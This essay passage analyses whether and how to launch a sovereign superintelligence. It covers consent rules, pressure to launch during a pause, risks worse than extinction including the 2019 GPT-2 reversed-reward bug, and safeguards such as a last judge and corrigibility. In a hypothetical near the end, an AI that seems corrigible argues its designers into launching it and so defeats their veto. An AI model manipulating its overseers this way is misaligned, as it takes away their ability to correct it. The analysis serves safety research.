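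### Who would have to consent

Someone has to turn "strong public buy-in" into a precise rule before anyone can apply it. Suppose three-quarters of the world's people live in countries where 70% favour a launch, and everyone else lives in countries where 30% do. Worldwide, 60% are in favour. The launch would pass under a simple majority rule but fail under one that required two-thirds support or a majority in every country. Somebody would also have to decide whether children vote, and what to do about countries where people can't vote freely.

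Requiring consent doesn't avoid the choice of an aggregation rule. People will disagree about which rule to use, partly because they can see which result each would give. They could vote on the rule, but that vote would need a rule too. Cederborg and Chi find the same regress in an AI assistant that is supposed to help "us" get what "we" want.

Unanimous consent is out of reach among billions of people, though it would leave nobody able to complain that a majority had overruled them. If each of eight billion people had one chance in a billion of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that nobody refused would be about 1 in 3,000 (author's calculation). Real people refuse far more often than that. Requiring unanimity would also give everyone a veto they could trade for concessions, and spiteful people could demand the most.

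People do found governments without solving this problem. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, any change needed the agreement of all thirteen states. The men who drafted its replacement in 1787 wrote that nine would be enough. No earlier rule authorised them to do this, but enough people went along with it, and the country could amend the result afterwards. A launch can't be amended afterwards, which is a reason to demand much broader agreement than any constitution has had.

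The regress is also a less serious problem for a consent condition than for a goal. In a vote on whether to launch, living people answer a yes-or-no question, and if the rule requires too much agreement, there is usually no launch. But a sovereign AI with a bad rule built into its goal would act on that rule. A project could therefore defend a somewhat arbitrary consent rule, such as 80% of adults in every region, as good enough, though it couldn't defend an arbitrary goal that way. Waiting doesn't have everyone's consent either, and people who are dying of something a superintelligence might cure could reasonably object to being outvoted.

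A large majority may also consent to something terrible without knowing that it is terrible. Consent is worth most when people understand what they are agreeing to, and for years nobody understood parliamentary CEV.

### Deadlines inside a pause

All these forms of delay rest on the assumption that people can take their time once they have stopped the race. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* disputes this. Cederborg and Chi suppose that somebody has built a limited AI that can shut down every rival project, so no outside competitor can make them hurry. The group that controls this AI may still face internal time pressure, because its members may hurry for fear of losing control to people with different values.

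In one imagined scenario, governments that are normally adversaries form a messy coalition. If the coalition can use its AI only by consensus, an election in one member country could leave it unable to act at all, even to stop rival projects. The governments may know that launching a sovereign AI is risky but think that letting the coalition collapse is riskier. They would then launch with whichever target looked best at the time. Some leaders might also want the big decisions made before they leave office.

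Cederborg worked out a more detailed case in his exchange with Herd. Suppose the limited AI takes orders only from the United Nations Security Council, where Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States each have a veto. He chose the Council because a resolution there seemed to him the only legal way to shut down every competing project. (The Council has since begun to take an interest. Charbel-Raphaël notes that, at France's initiative, it has taken up loss of control over AI for the first time.)

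All five governments agree on a target for a sovereign AI, and they agree that it would be wise to study the target for longer in case it has a hidden flaw. Then a new political movement that wants a different target starts to gain support in one of the five countries. If the movement wins power there, it can veto the launch. If it never loses power again, the deadlock lasts until it controls all five countries and can launch the AI it prefers. The present governments have to act quickly or risk losing the decision permanently.

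Some invented numbers show how strong this pressure could be. If each of the five governments has a 5% chance per year of falling to the movement, independently of the others, the chance that all five survive is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, over one year and about 46% over three. So if they studied for three more years, they would more likely than not lose the chance to launch.

Now suppose they think there is a 5% chance that the target has a hidden flaw, and that a year of study would find such a flaw half the time. Let a good launch be worth 1, a deadlock 0, and a flawed launch −*L*. Launching now is worth

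0.95 − 0.05*L*

Waiting a year, and then launching if nobody has found a flaw and all five governments survive, is worth

0.77 × (0.95 − 0.025*L*)

Launching now is better if *L* is less than about 7 (author's calculations). Governments that consider a flawed launch about as bad as a good one is good would hurry. If they considered it a thousand times worse, they wouldn't launch now or next year. Even careful, intelligent governments could hurry if they underestimate how bad a flawed target can be, which is easy to do if nobody has shown them an example. They have even more reason to hurry if they think the movement's target would be worse than a deadlock.

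Giving control to ordinary voters doesn't remove the problem. Cederborg imagines a limited AI that will allow a launch only if two-thirds of a global electorate vote for it. A large majority cares about protecting ecosystems. A growing minority cares more about the suffering of wild animals, and wants the sovereign AI to consult animals' wishes too. The majority can see its support shrinking and may launch while it still has the votes. The public spends years arguing about whether to include animals, but both sides' proposals use the same rule for combining wishes, and a hidden flaw in that rule makes either proposal horrific.

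He also describes a group of people who made themselves much more intelligent and then uploaded their minds to a computer, where a limited AI protects them from all outside threats. The newest generation discovers that the latest enhancement has changed its values. The older generations can vote to take away its influence if they find out, so it has a reason to push for an early launch, and it is probably very persuasive. This case needs many more assumptions than the others. It is meant to show that even unlimited time and very clever people may not be enough.

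A supporter of delay might reply to the Security Council example that if the limited AI goes on suppressing rival projects by default, and the Council has to agree only on a launch, a deadlock just prolongs the pause. The governments that wanted to launch will be disappointed, but everyone else is safe. The danger is greatest when continued suppression needs fresh agreement, because losing one member's support would then restart the race. Whoever sets up the limited AI should avoid that arrangement if they can.

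Governments could also borrow from Sweden, where parliament has to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. If a launch needed two votes several years apart, the present governments couldn't gain anything by skipping the analysis. But governments that control the AI could agree to repeal the waiting period, unless the AI refused to let them. An AI that refused would be enforcing a decision locked in beforehand. Cederborg and Chi warn that the more reliably an AI prevents people from aiming at a bad target, the more its builders must already have decided about what makes a target bad. A fixed waiting period would at least require them to decide very little in advance.

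Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence despite the treaty against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves. That pressure would come from fear of an outsider, but the Security Council example shows that leaders could face a similar choice even if inspections worked perfectly.

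### Whether to look for flaws now

Cederborg and Chi conclude that people should start looking for flaws in proposed targets immediately, because nobody knows how long the work will take or how long a pause will last. They would have researchers propose a target, wait for somebody to find a critical flaw, adjust the proposal, and repeat, though they don't promise that this will produce a good target. Finding a flaw makes it less likely that someone will launch an AI with it. If part of a shrinking majority learned why its favourite target would lead to a specific horror, it might hesitate even if that meant losing power.

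When they wrote, they knew of nobody doing this full time. A researcher from Orthogonal, a group that works on mathematical definitions of goals for AI, replied that his field was neglected but existed. Cederborg answered that trying to design and hit a target could teach useful skills, but was no substitute for a project devoted to finding flaws in everyone's targets.

Charbel-Raphaël thinks nobody should create a sovereign AI. Cederborg answered that this work would be useful even if every sovereign AI would be a mistake, because showing people what a particular one would do might persuade them to abandon it. Someone who wants to launch soon and someone who never wants to launch can therefore work together on this, much as people who disagree about lockdowns can work on the same vaccine. Charbel-Raphaël said this was fair enough, but he didn't think the work was a priority and couldn't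 see how to apply it to the kind of AI that companies now build. Cederborg replied that somebody might build a sovereign AI by other methods, and that there might be little time to study its target later.

Herd agreed with much of this but had different priorities. He thought instruction-following deserves attention first, because developers are already aiming for it and may be reluctant to change course if they discover a flaw late. He also considered a pause too unlikely to be worth thinking about. Cederborg replied that his own argument doesn't require a pause, because whatever happens first, some group of people may eventually be able to choose a target for a sovereign AI, and they will need to know which targets are dangerous.

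Nathan Helm-Burger, another participant in these discussions, expects governments and armed forces to be extremely reluctant to hand over power irrevocably, even to an AI they believe shares their values, and to reject any target that compromises those values for the sake of other people's. He is probably right about most generals today, but less clearly right about a government that is about to lose power anyway, which is the case Cederborg worries about. Helm-Burger guessed that a pause of about ten years might be feasible, and thought the next two or three years should go towards securing one.

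Cederborg also suspected that other people were already studying targets in private. Admitting to such work is unpopular and might provoke rivals who fear that the result will leave out their values. He granted that a secret researcher might speak up in time to prevent a disaster, but pointed out that flaws are easier to find when people publish their proposals and criticise each other's.

Helm-Burger supported recruiting people from outside AI safety to do this work, though he wasn't convinced that anyone already in the field, including himself, should switch to it. Cederborg says he doesn't know what share of effort should go to it, only that the share can't be zero.

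## Whether outcomes worse than extinction should rule out a launch

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the years of life that people could gain from a launch with the years they could lose. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 if a launch goes well. Launching then gives them a longer life on average unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. Bostrom assumes that life is worth living both before and after a launch, which makes death the worst possible outcome in the model. He also leaves the treatment of digital minds that have moral status to later work. These simplifications suit the question he asks, but anyone launching something like parliamentary CEV has to consider outcomes that people would find worse than death.

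### Adding a fate worse than death to the model

Suppose a launch can't cause extinction, but has some chance *p* of causing an outcome valued at −1,400,000 life-years. That could be 1,400 years of life in which each year is a thousand times as bad as an ordinary year is good. Launching beats 40 more years of ordinary life if

1,400(1 − *p*) − 1,400,000*p* > 40

which holds when *p* is below about 0.097%, or 1 in 1,030. The acceptable risk has fallen from 97% to less than a tenth of a percent because of one number, which the author invented for this illustration. Other numbers give very different answers:

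| Value of the worst outcome, in life-years | Highest acceptable chance of it |
|---|---|
| 0 (death) | 97% |
| −1,400 | 49% |
| −140,000 | 0.96% |
| −1,400,000 | 0.097% |
| −1.4 billion | about 1 in a million |
| −10³⁰ | about 1 in 7 × 10²⁶ |

(Author's calculations.)

The last row corresponds to Cederborg's example of a "lesser" punishment, in which 10¹⁵ minds suffer for 10¹⁵ years each, if every year counts as −1. When the number assumed for how bad the worst outcome would be is large, the acceptable chance of that outcome is roughly 1,360 divided by that number. Nobody knows how to measure the number, so the model can't settle whether to launch. People can only use it to calculate what chance would be acceptable given their own view of how bad the worst outcome is.

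The chance of extinction has little effect on the acceptable chance of the terrible outcome. If the launch also had a 50% chance of killing everyone, that limit would fall from 0.097% to about 0.047%. Two people who disagree widely about the chance of extinction could set limits that differ by only about a factor of two. If they disagreed about how bad torment can get, their limits might differ by a factor of a billion.

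Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), argue that risks of vast suffering are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. If each had a 1% chance, and we valued the vast-suffering outcome at −1,400,000 life-years, the launch would be disastrous, worth about −12,600 life-years. If we valued that outcome at −14,000 instead, the launch would be worth about 1,230 and would easily beat waiting (author's calculations). So "comparable severity" isn't precise enough to decide whether to launch either.

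### Why a nearly right goal may be worse than a random one

An AI with an almost correct version of human values, unlike one that only wants paperclips, might try to fill the universe with minds and then treat them badly. Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, calls this a "near miss" on his website Reducing Suffering.

In one scenario, an AI has a perfect description of what humanity values, but a sign error makes it minimise those values instead of maximising them. The accuracy of the description makes the result worse. Tomasik calls this a toy example, since error-correcting memory and independent checks should prevent most such errors. In another scenario, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it fills the universe with minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each would suffer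 much less than a reversed AI's victims, because the suffering is a side effect. But this case seems more likely, since a vague understanding of happiness would be enough to cause it.

Slightly wrong instructions can be worse than useless in ordinary life too. In 2016 John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email made to look like it came from Google, and an aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real. Charles Delavan, one of the staff, meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Attackers then got into the account, which would not have happened if he had replied with gibberish.

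The danger is greatest for people who want to minimise something that is rare by default. Tomasik supposes that the future will contain only a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Giving an AI a concern for suffering could prevent that millionth at most, while an AI with the concern reversed would create all the suffering the future could contain. On these figures, the concern does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't claim it settles the matter. The millionth is as much a guess as the −1,400,000 above.

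He also thinks the risk of a near miss rises and then falls as alignment research improves. The risk is close to zero if nobody tries to give an AI human values, and zero if someone does it perfectly. Nobody knows whether we are before or after the peak. It is also unclear whether near misses cause more suffering overall than AIs with no human values. A paperclip maximiser might run simulations full of agony whenever they helped it make paperclips, while an AI with distorted human values might at least have learned to avoid torture. The argument gives good reason to think that partial success has its own dangers, but it doesn't show that we'd be safer with an AI that has no human values at all.

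### Keeping the design away from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) defines a hyperexistential risk as any AI whose effects would be worse than killing everyone quickly and filling the universe with paperclips. He advises designers to choose a design that no simple error could turn into such an AI. A simple error could turn an AI that maximises our true values, *V*, into one that minimises them. The maximising AI may also be open to extortion, because another agent can see that threatening to minimise *V* would be most effective.

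Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the AI's goal. The designers could make the goal *V* + *W*, where *W* treats a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it as the worst thing in the universe. If the goal's sign flipped, the AI would produce endless sheets of this paper, which is no worse than paperclips. But an AI whose goal had not flipped might notice that nobody would make such paper if *W* didn't exist, and build a successor without *W*. Yudkowsky suggests replacing the paper with an event that would happen occasionally anyway, so that the AI has an ordinary reason to keep *W*, but he prefers a different solution.

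His preferred solution is to leave a full description of human values out of an early AI. People could give it limited tasks, have it avoid all side effects except those they approve, and train it with one label, "bad", for death and everything worse than death. Reversing its goal would then produce something awful, but the AI wouldn't have the information to single out torment.

Designers can stay well away from designs that would lead to a fate worse than death, because far fewer goals would cause one than would cause extinction. Most simple goals would merely kill us. Designers can't stay as far from extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if someone removed its internal limits.

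CEV is incompatible with Yudkowsky's principle, because an AI has to learn what people would most hate in order to do what they would want on reflection. He isn't contradicting himself, since the principle is about early limited AIs, which he recommends building before CEV. But a project that later moves on to CEV gives up this protection and the ability to correct the AI at the same time.

### What happened when OpenAI flipped a sign

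A milder version of this error has already happened. In 2019, OpenAI researchers used human ratings of its writing to train GPT‑2, a language model that was small by later standards, with 774 million parameters (*Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, 2019). Training rewarded text that people rated highly, and a separate penalty kept the model from drifting too far from natural language.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a bug, introduced while reorganising code, that reversed the reward and trained a model to produce whatever people rated lowest. Reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original model's writing, and the model kept writing natural English. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon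 wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it finished. They called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output" and suggested giving every rater a way to stop a training run.

The accident fits Yudkowsky's warning quite well. The raters' instructions described one kind of text as especially bad, which gave a reversed system a definite target, and the part of the system that kept its output competent still worked. However, the output was "maximally bad" only by the standard of those instructions. Nobody suffered much, and the researchers could correct the code and start again.

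In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the accident, one participant first put the chance of something like this happening in a superintelligence at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. They lowered it about tenfold after another participant argued that people would notice and turn the system off. The second participant thought that if an AI started out knowing nothing and learned from a reversed goal, the chance that it killed everyone before anyone noticed was below one in a million, because it would most likely fail to learn anything.

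The same participant accepted that a sign error would be more plausible if developers first built a very capable AI and then inserted a goal, but doubted that anyone would build AI this way. This exception matters for CEV because Arbital's recommended route involves training a capable AI first and giving it CEV later. Even GPT‑2 had learned to write before anyone trained it on ratings. The one-in-a-million estimate therefore applies to a kind of project that anyone planning to launch CEV is unlikely to run.

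### Suffering among those whose wishes don't count

CEV might also cause vast suffering even if it worked as designed. The philosopher Adrià Moret argues that if an AI consults only human wishes, it will protect animals and digital minds only as far as humans, on reflection, care about them. He asks us to imagine an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of men, or only those of an AI company's chief executive. Those wishes might turn out to be kind to everyone else, but nobody left out would want to rely on that. Animals have more reason to worry than those people would, given how we treat them on factory farms for a small gain in pleasure.

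A civilisation that cared little about non-human minds might spread wildlife to other planets, run detailed simulations of evolution, or build programs out of smaller programs that can suffer. Digital minds would be especially vulnerable because they may be easy to copy and people may not be able to tell whether they are suffering. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* similarly warns that aligning AI with our present values could lock in their flaws. Extrapolating those values is a partial answer, but more thought may not make people care enough about minds very unlike their own.

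Moret's remedy is Sentientist CEV, in which the AI extrapolates the wishes of every being that can feel. A new being's wishes count as soon as it exists, but not before, because an AI that tried to satisfy everyone it expected to exist could create huge numbers of minds with easily satisfied wishes and ignore the rest of us. If the AI started something that made a trillion minds suffer, their wishes would immediately weigh against continuing. Moret thinks such wishes would also outweigh those of any predators whose extrapolated wishes favoured hunting.

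Whether this remedy works depends on how the AI combines all these wishes. Anyone who can create minds could repeat Dr. Evil's trick. Moret expects the beings already included to foresee such tricks and not want them, and most of them may. In a parliament that starts from a random dictator, adding delegates who dread suffering would also give a cruel delegate more people to threaten. Sentientist CEV therefore needs a sound aggregation rule even more than ordinary CEV does.

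Moret's proposal also makes near misses worse, as he admits. An AI that values digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then fail to recognise their suffering. Tomasik makes the same point about animals with a crude calculation. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and a cow's about 3 billion, so the computing power that simulates one person might simulate 28 cows, and many animal advocates value a cow at more than a 28th of a person. By that weighting, including cows would increase the total suffering if the AI botched the minds it made. Moret also worries that people who want ordinary CEV would fight his proposal and leave animals worse off than before. He therefore doesn't claim that a project should choose it, all things considered.

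### Four ways to decide

Suppose a launch has a 0.05% chance of ending in the terrible outcome. Not launching has a 0.01% chance of the same outcome, because somebody else may build a sovereign AI. Otherwise people get 1,400 years if the project launches and 40 if it doesn't. Four standards give the following verdicts (author's calculations):

| Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Highest expected value, with the worst outcome at −1,400,000 | Launch (about 699 against −100) |
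| Highest expected value, with the worst outcome at −1.4 billion | Don't launch (about −699,000 against −140,000) |
| Never accept more than a 0.1% chance of the worst outcome | Either option is allowed |
| Never accept more than a 0.001% chance of it | Neither option is allowed |
| Never accept any chance of it | Neither option is allowed |
| Choose the option whose worst case is least bad | A tie |

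Maximising expected value counts the benefits of launching as well as the risks, but the verdict depends on an invented number for how bad an outcome worse than extinction would be. A fixed ceiling on the probability of such an outcome removes the need for that number. It also makes it harder for a project to justify a launch by promising larger benefits. But someone has to choose the ceiling, and a project with a 0.09% risk would pass a ceiling of 0.1% even if another month's work would halve the risk.

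An absolute veto rests on the view that no benefit could justify risking some outcomes. Anyone who would be tormented in such an outcome has an obvious reason to favor a veto. But no one can show that the chance is exactly zero, and Moret argues that it would be unreasonable to demand this even of Sentientist CEV. In practice, people who apply a veto ignore chances they consider too small, so they are using a ceiling on the acceptable chance without stating it.

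Choosing the option with the least bad worst case requires no probabilities, which is useful when nobody can estimate them. But it also treats a one-in-a-trillion chance of the worst outcome the same as a one-in-two chance. If only launching could lead to torment, this standard would rule out ever launching. If not launching could lead to torment too, the options would tie, and one could then choose whichever is less likely to end in the worst outcome.

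Someone who maximizes expected value and considers the worst outcome bad enough should mostly choose whichever option makes that outcome less likely. If the outcome is valued at −1,400,000, launching has the higher expected value as long as it raises the chance of that outcome by less than about 0.1 percentage points compared with not launching. At −1.4 billion, the limit is about one in a million, and it keeps shrinking as the outcome gets worse (author's calculations).

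### The objection from tiny probabilities

If even a tiny chance of a bad enough outcome overrides everything else, anyone who can describe a terrible outcome can control every decision. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger says he is God and will torture an unimaginable number of people unless you give him five dollars. One participant in the discussion of the OpenAI bug wouldn't pay, even though they would put the chance that the stranger is telling the truth at one in a million.

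Another participant replied that the mugger is making a threat, and it is sensible not to reward threats. Nobody is using a programming error to threaten us. The first participant answered that they would also refuse to change their life because of a small chance of hell, where nobody is trying to exploit them. This seems right. Resistance to threats explains part of our reaction to the mugger, but we also distrust arguments that rest on very small probabilities of very large stakes.

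A better reply is to examine where the probability comes from. The participant who gave the one-in-a-million figure for a blank AI said they stopped there partly because smaller probabilities are strange and call for care. They accepted that nobody should base a decision on a number chosen for that reason. But someone else had arrived at a similar figure because a sign error had already happened at a major AI company. Sign errors are therefore a known cause with a real example, and a mugger can offer no comparable evidence. Still, we can't infer from one accident in a language model whether the chance for a superintelligence is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

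Precautions can also make sense when the risk is too low to justify giving up a launch. If another hour of checking the code would remove most of the risk of a sign error, a project should spend the hour. Developers can do this quietly, so it doesn't raise one participant's worry that campaigning about the risk would make machine-learning researchers think people concerned about AI are crazy.

A harder form of the objection is that not launching could also lead to the worst outcome. Bostrom warns that a pause could push AI work towards less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states. If a worse project will follow, refusing to launch because of a tiny chance of torment may create a larger chance of it. Sotala and Gloor also point out that superintelligence could help to prevent vast suffering as well as cause it, so never having one would mean giving up that possible help.

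The argument that somebody worse will launch works well against a standard that examines only the launch, but "worse" could mean more likely to kill everyone or more likely to torment people. A careless project is more likely to kill everyone, but it may be less likely to torment anyone, because it will probably miss human values by a wide margin. By the near-miss argument, a careful team that is 95% of the way to installing CEV might have more reason to fear the worst outcome than a reckless team that has no idea what goals its AI has. The argument that somebody worse will launch is much stronger if the rival is cruel, or is careful and has chosen a bad target. A project that uses this argument should say which kind of rival it has in mind.

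None of the replies justifies an absolute veto, but they do support refusing a particular launch when three conditions hold: it could end in torment in a specific way, the team can't show that it has prevented this, and waiting seems less likely to end as badly. These conditions would easily rule out launching parliamentary CEV.

### What would narrow the probabilities

Testing can rule out large risks much more easily than small ones. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Getting below 0.097% would take about 3,100 clean trials, and below one in a million about three million (author's calculations). The trials would also have to resemble the real launch, which is hard to arrange for something that happens once.

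Aircraft engineers face similar limits and still reach very low failure rates, partly by combining the records of separate parts. An AI project could do some of this for sign errors by planting reversed signs in hundreds of small training runs, recording how many its checks catch and how quickly, and seeing when a reversed goal produces competent harm instead of nonsense. Given the 2019 accident, it could also vary the penalty that keeps the output natural. Researchers could also test whether, as Yudkowsky hopes, a single "bad" label stops a model from learning which outcomes are worst.

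Judging the risk of flaws in the goal itself takes different evidence, because no number of clean training runs would have exposed the flaw in parliamentary CEV. The best evidence would be how often determined critics still find catastrophic flaws in goals that have already survived years of criticism. Progress on the risk to animals and digital minds depends on finding out which systems can suffer, and on whether people who learn more about them come to care. A project that can't tell whether the minds it plans to create will be happy could reduce this risk without new science by not creating them.

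## Whether a veto, a correctable AI or a wiser delegate would catch a bad goal

Developers who aren't sure their AI's goal is free of flaws might still want to launch it if they expected to catch any flaw in time. Someone could inspect the predicted result and veto it. The developers could also build the AI to accept correction, leave the hardest choices to a wiser version of some person, or ask an AI assistant to look for mistakes. These safeguards all sound sensible, but people could also use any of them to justify launching an AI they would otherwise have left switched off.

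### A judge who can only say yes or no

In 2004, Yudkowsky suggested a last judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the future the AI predicts and could answer only yes or no.

A judge who could say more than yes or no might start editing the future. Yudkowsky didn't want the careful al-Qaeda programmers in his thought experiment to discover that everyone ends up an atheist, because they would be tempted to meddle. A yes-or-no answer leaves less room for this, although a judge could still steer the result by saying no until he gets one he likes.

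Deciding what the judge should approve is harder. Yudkowsky was certain that something about even a very good future would horrify people today. Abolitionists from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been glad that slavery was gone, but most would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake. He also imagined a future in which infants are allowed to grow into strange minds that never become human. The judge sees the parents weeping, reads a wise-sounding defence of the policy, and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen, but he admitted that he would get some of ten such questions wrong.

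A last judge could get the strange cases wrong and still be useful. The best argument for having one is that the worst outcomes should also be the easiest to recognise. If an AI were going to torment most of humanity to satisfy a few fanatics, nearly anyone tolerant enough for the job would reject it. But the judge has to see what would really happen, and spending one minute on each of eight billion lives would take about 15,000 years (author's calculation). A human judge would therefore have to rely on a summary, probably written by the AI being judged.

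The project could instead extrapolate somebody and let that extrapolated person, the judge, switch the AI off. Cederborg examines this version in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023). The off switch might not work, or reckless people might remove it because they are certain their goal is right. Sensible people might also disable it after several vetoes if they think the judge is faulty and a rival is about to launch something known to be terrible.

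A team could easily disable a working judge by mistake. Suppose the team thinks there is a 5% chance that its judge is broken and rejects everything, and that a working judge would reject a third of its designs. After three vetoes in a row, the team should put the chance that the judge is broken at about 59% (author's calculation). But this assumes that the designs fail independently. If all three share a hidden flaw, a working judge would also reject all three, and the team would be disabling a judge that was right each time.

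A veto that works perfectly can still let a bad goal through if the extrapolation distorts the judge. In Cederborg's example, the project tries to extrapolate Steve using a mistaken idea of what a human mind is. The procedure produces something based on Steve's neurons that isn't Steve. It is clever enough to understand what has happened and see that the AI's goal is bad. But it also knows that it didn't come from a human, and it feels so uncomfortable about interfering with a human project that it approves the launch. The real Steve wouldn't feel that way, but he doesn't know what is wrong with the goal, or he wouldn't have joined the project.

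This particular story is far-fetched. A more worrying possibility is that the judge and the AI's goal share a mistake, since both depend on extrapolation. A natural precaution would be to require the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it, but Cederborg points out that this favours minds that approve of any procedure that produces them. The requirement would also exclude a judge who noticed the shared mistake, because that judge would disapprove of its own extrapolation.

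Suppose a project has a 10% chance of choosing a terrible goal, and an independent judge would catch 90% of terrible goals. The chance that a terrible goal gets through is then 1%. If half of the terrible goals result from a mistake that the judge shares, and the judge catches none of those, the chance is 5.5% (author's calculations). Making the judge cleverer wouldn't help much with goals that result from a shared mistake.

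A different kind of judge would help more, for instance if some ordinary people who haven't been extrapolated also had a veto. Cederborg doubts that Steve's own veto would help, because Steve doesn't understand the problem. That would matter if Steve were judging the design, but if he could see the outcome, he could object to his neighbours being tortured without knowing any bargaining theory.

### An AI that accepts correction

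Missing some flaws before launch could be acceptable if people could repair the AI afterwards. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which gives the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view, describes the institute's 2014 proposal to make highly capable AIs corrigible, or "able to be corrected". Such an AI would reliably cooperate with its programmers even as it became more powerful, and even though its goals weren't yet quite right.

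A sovereign AI is hard to make corrigible. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* distinguishes between an AI so good that nobody wants to stop it, which is what a sovereign is supposed to be, and an AI that people can stop and redirect. A sovereign treats a command only as evidence of what people want. In one of the essay's jokes, an AI consults humans by asking their favourite colour, hears that it is red, then kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips.

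Strictly speaking, an AI is not yet a sovereign if people can still count on correcting it. Corrigibility can postpone the launch of a sovereign, perhaps for a long time. But a project that wants a true sovereign must eventually give up corrigibility, and will then need some other reason to trust the AI's goal. Max Harms, who discussed corrigibility in an interview with Robert Wiblin, avoids this problem by not aiming for a sovereign. He would give an AI no values of its own and have it defer entirely to its human operators.

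One hopeful argument is that designers only need to make an AI corrigible enough for it to help with the rest. Even if the AI knows only roughly what its overseer wants, it should know that the overseer would like it to understand better. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes this argument and disputes it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is also pessimistic, and expects corrigibility to become harder to train into AIs as they become more capable. Even if the hopeful argument is right, it only shows that the AI would come to understand what its overseer wants. If the overseer wanted to build parliamentary CEV and didn't know about its flaw, the AI would expertly help build it.

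Cederborg describes a more specific danger in *Corrigibility could make things worse* (2024). His scenario goes roughly like this:

1. A team finds a way to make a limited AI corrigible. It works perfectly, and the AI buys the team time by stopping other projects.
2. The team then builds a sovereign along the lines of CEV. They can't work out what future its goal implies and aren't sure they would want it, so they use the same method to make this AI corrigible too.
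3. The method makes an AI consult its designers before it does anything. It may act only if they are fully informed and all agree, and it may influence them only through explanations that meet a definition of acceptable.
4. The limited AI had no particular future to argue for, but the sovereign does. Once it is clever enough to work out that future, it finds an acceptable explanation that convinces everyone they have a duty to bring it about.
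5. The AI tells the designers how it persuaded them. They still feel bound by the duty, so they tell it to go ahead.

The designers keep their veto throughout, but the AI can always persuade them not to use it. If the goal is something like parliamentary CEV, they would have been better off without the method, because it let them build the sovereign and made them confident enough to launch it.

A reader objected that the sovereign AI isn't corrigible enough, since it influences people in ways they don't want. Cederborg agreed that it isn't corrigible at all. The problem is that its designers think it is, because their method worked on a limited AI. More successes with limited AIs wouldn't show whether the method also works on a sovereign.

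The same thing can happen with a single AI that is corrigible about some subjects and not others. In another of Cederborg's examples, a team tells its assistant to shut down all hardware capable of running a powerful AI. The assistant declines and points out that human brains might qualify. When the team excludes biological hardware, it asks whether it should delete itself or move to a biological machine. An assistant this careful would be easy to trust. Then somebody asks it to explain parliamentary CEV. A proper explanation has to include the moral theory behind the proposal, but the assistant's definition of an acceptable explanation wasn't designed for moral theories. The team ends up feeling obliged to build parliamentary CEV, whatever the consequences.

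These examples assume that an AI could argue intelligent people into almost anything, even after telling them what it had done. A team could partly test this assumption by having its AI argue to volunteers for goals the team already knows are terrible. If the volunteers are persuaded, the definition of acceptable explanation is flawed. Failure to persuade them would be weaker evidence that the definition works, because a sovereign might argue much harder for its own goal. The team could also require approval from people who have never spoken to the AI.

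Cederborg doesn't think people should give up on corrigibility. He tentatively guesses that if corrigibility is feasible at all, progress on it significantly reduces the chance of an outcome worse than extinction. That seems right for a limited AI, which people can keep correcting.

### Letting someone wiser choose the rule

Much of the trouble with CEV comes from the aggregation rule. Instead of choosing one themselves, the builders could extrapolate a thoughtful person and let that extrapolated person choose. We do something similar when we let a doctor pick a treatment, and an extrapolated person could be far wiser than any doctor.

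Builders who let a wiser version of some person choose the rule for combining people's wishes still have to choose that person and a procedure for making them wiser. Very intelligent people who study a bridge should come to agree about how much weight it can hold, because that question has a right answer. Cederborg argues that there is no right answer about which rule or which procedure to use, however clever the minds that compare them. A project could map one person onto an enormous number of possible wiser minds, none of which is objectively the right one.

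There is also no correct distance to extrapolate. A short extrapolation may stop before the person understands what is wrong with a rule, while a longer one may produce a mind whose opinions the original person can't understand. Cederborg doesn't think the builders could tell from either result that something had gone wrong. Mistaken assumptions in the procedure may also do more damage the further it extrapolates.

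Cederborg illustrates how much can depend on the details by adding another group of fanatics to parliamentary CEV, slightly larger than the one that dominated it before. Under their holy law, any world created by bargaining with heretics is an abomination, but they must also do everything they can to have their children brought up in the right religion, which in the parliament requires bargaining. If extrapolation makes their delegates refuse to bargain, the original fanatics win, and if it makes them bargain, the new group wins and its religion shapes the universe. The outcome therefore depends on how the extrapolation procedure settles a conflict that its designers have probably never heard of.

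The best reply is that a wise delegate could avoid terrible rules even if no rule is best. People missed the flaw in parliamentary CEV largely because they hadn't worked out what the rule would do, and intelligence helps with that. A decent person who could work out the consequences of twenty rules would probably reject the ones that let sadists control the outcome. The delegate's decency then matters as much as its intelligence, and the builders have to judge its decency before they hand over the choice.

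They would keep more of the benefit and take less of the risk if the delegate only advised them. It could tell living people why a rule is dangerous, and they could check its reasoning. If nobody can understand its advice, the delegate isn't much use as an adviser, but that is also a good reason not to let it decide.

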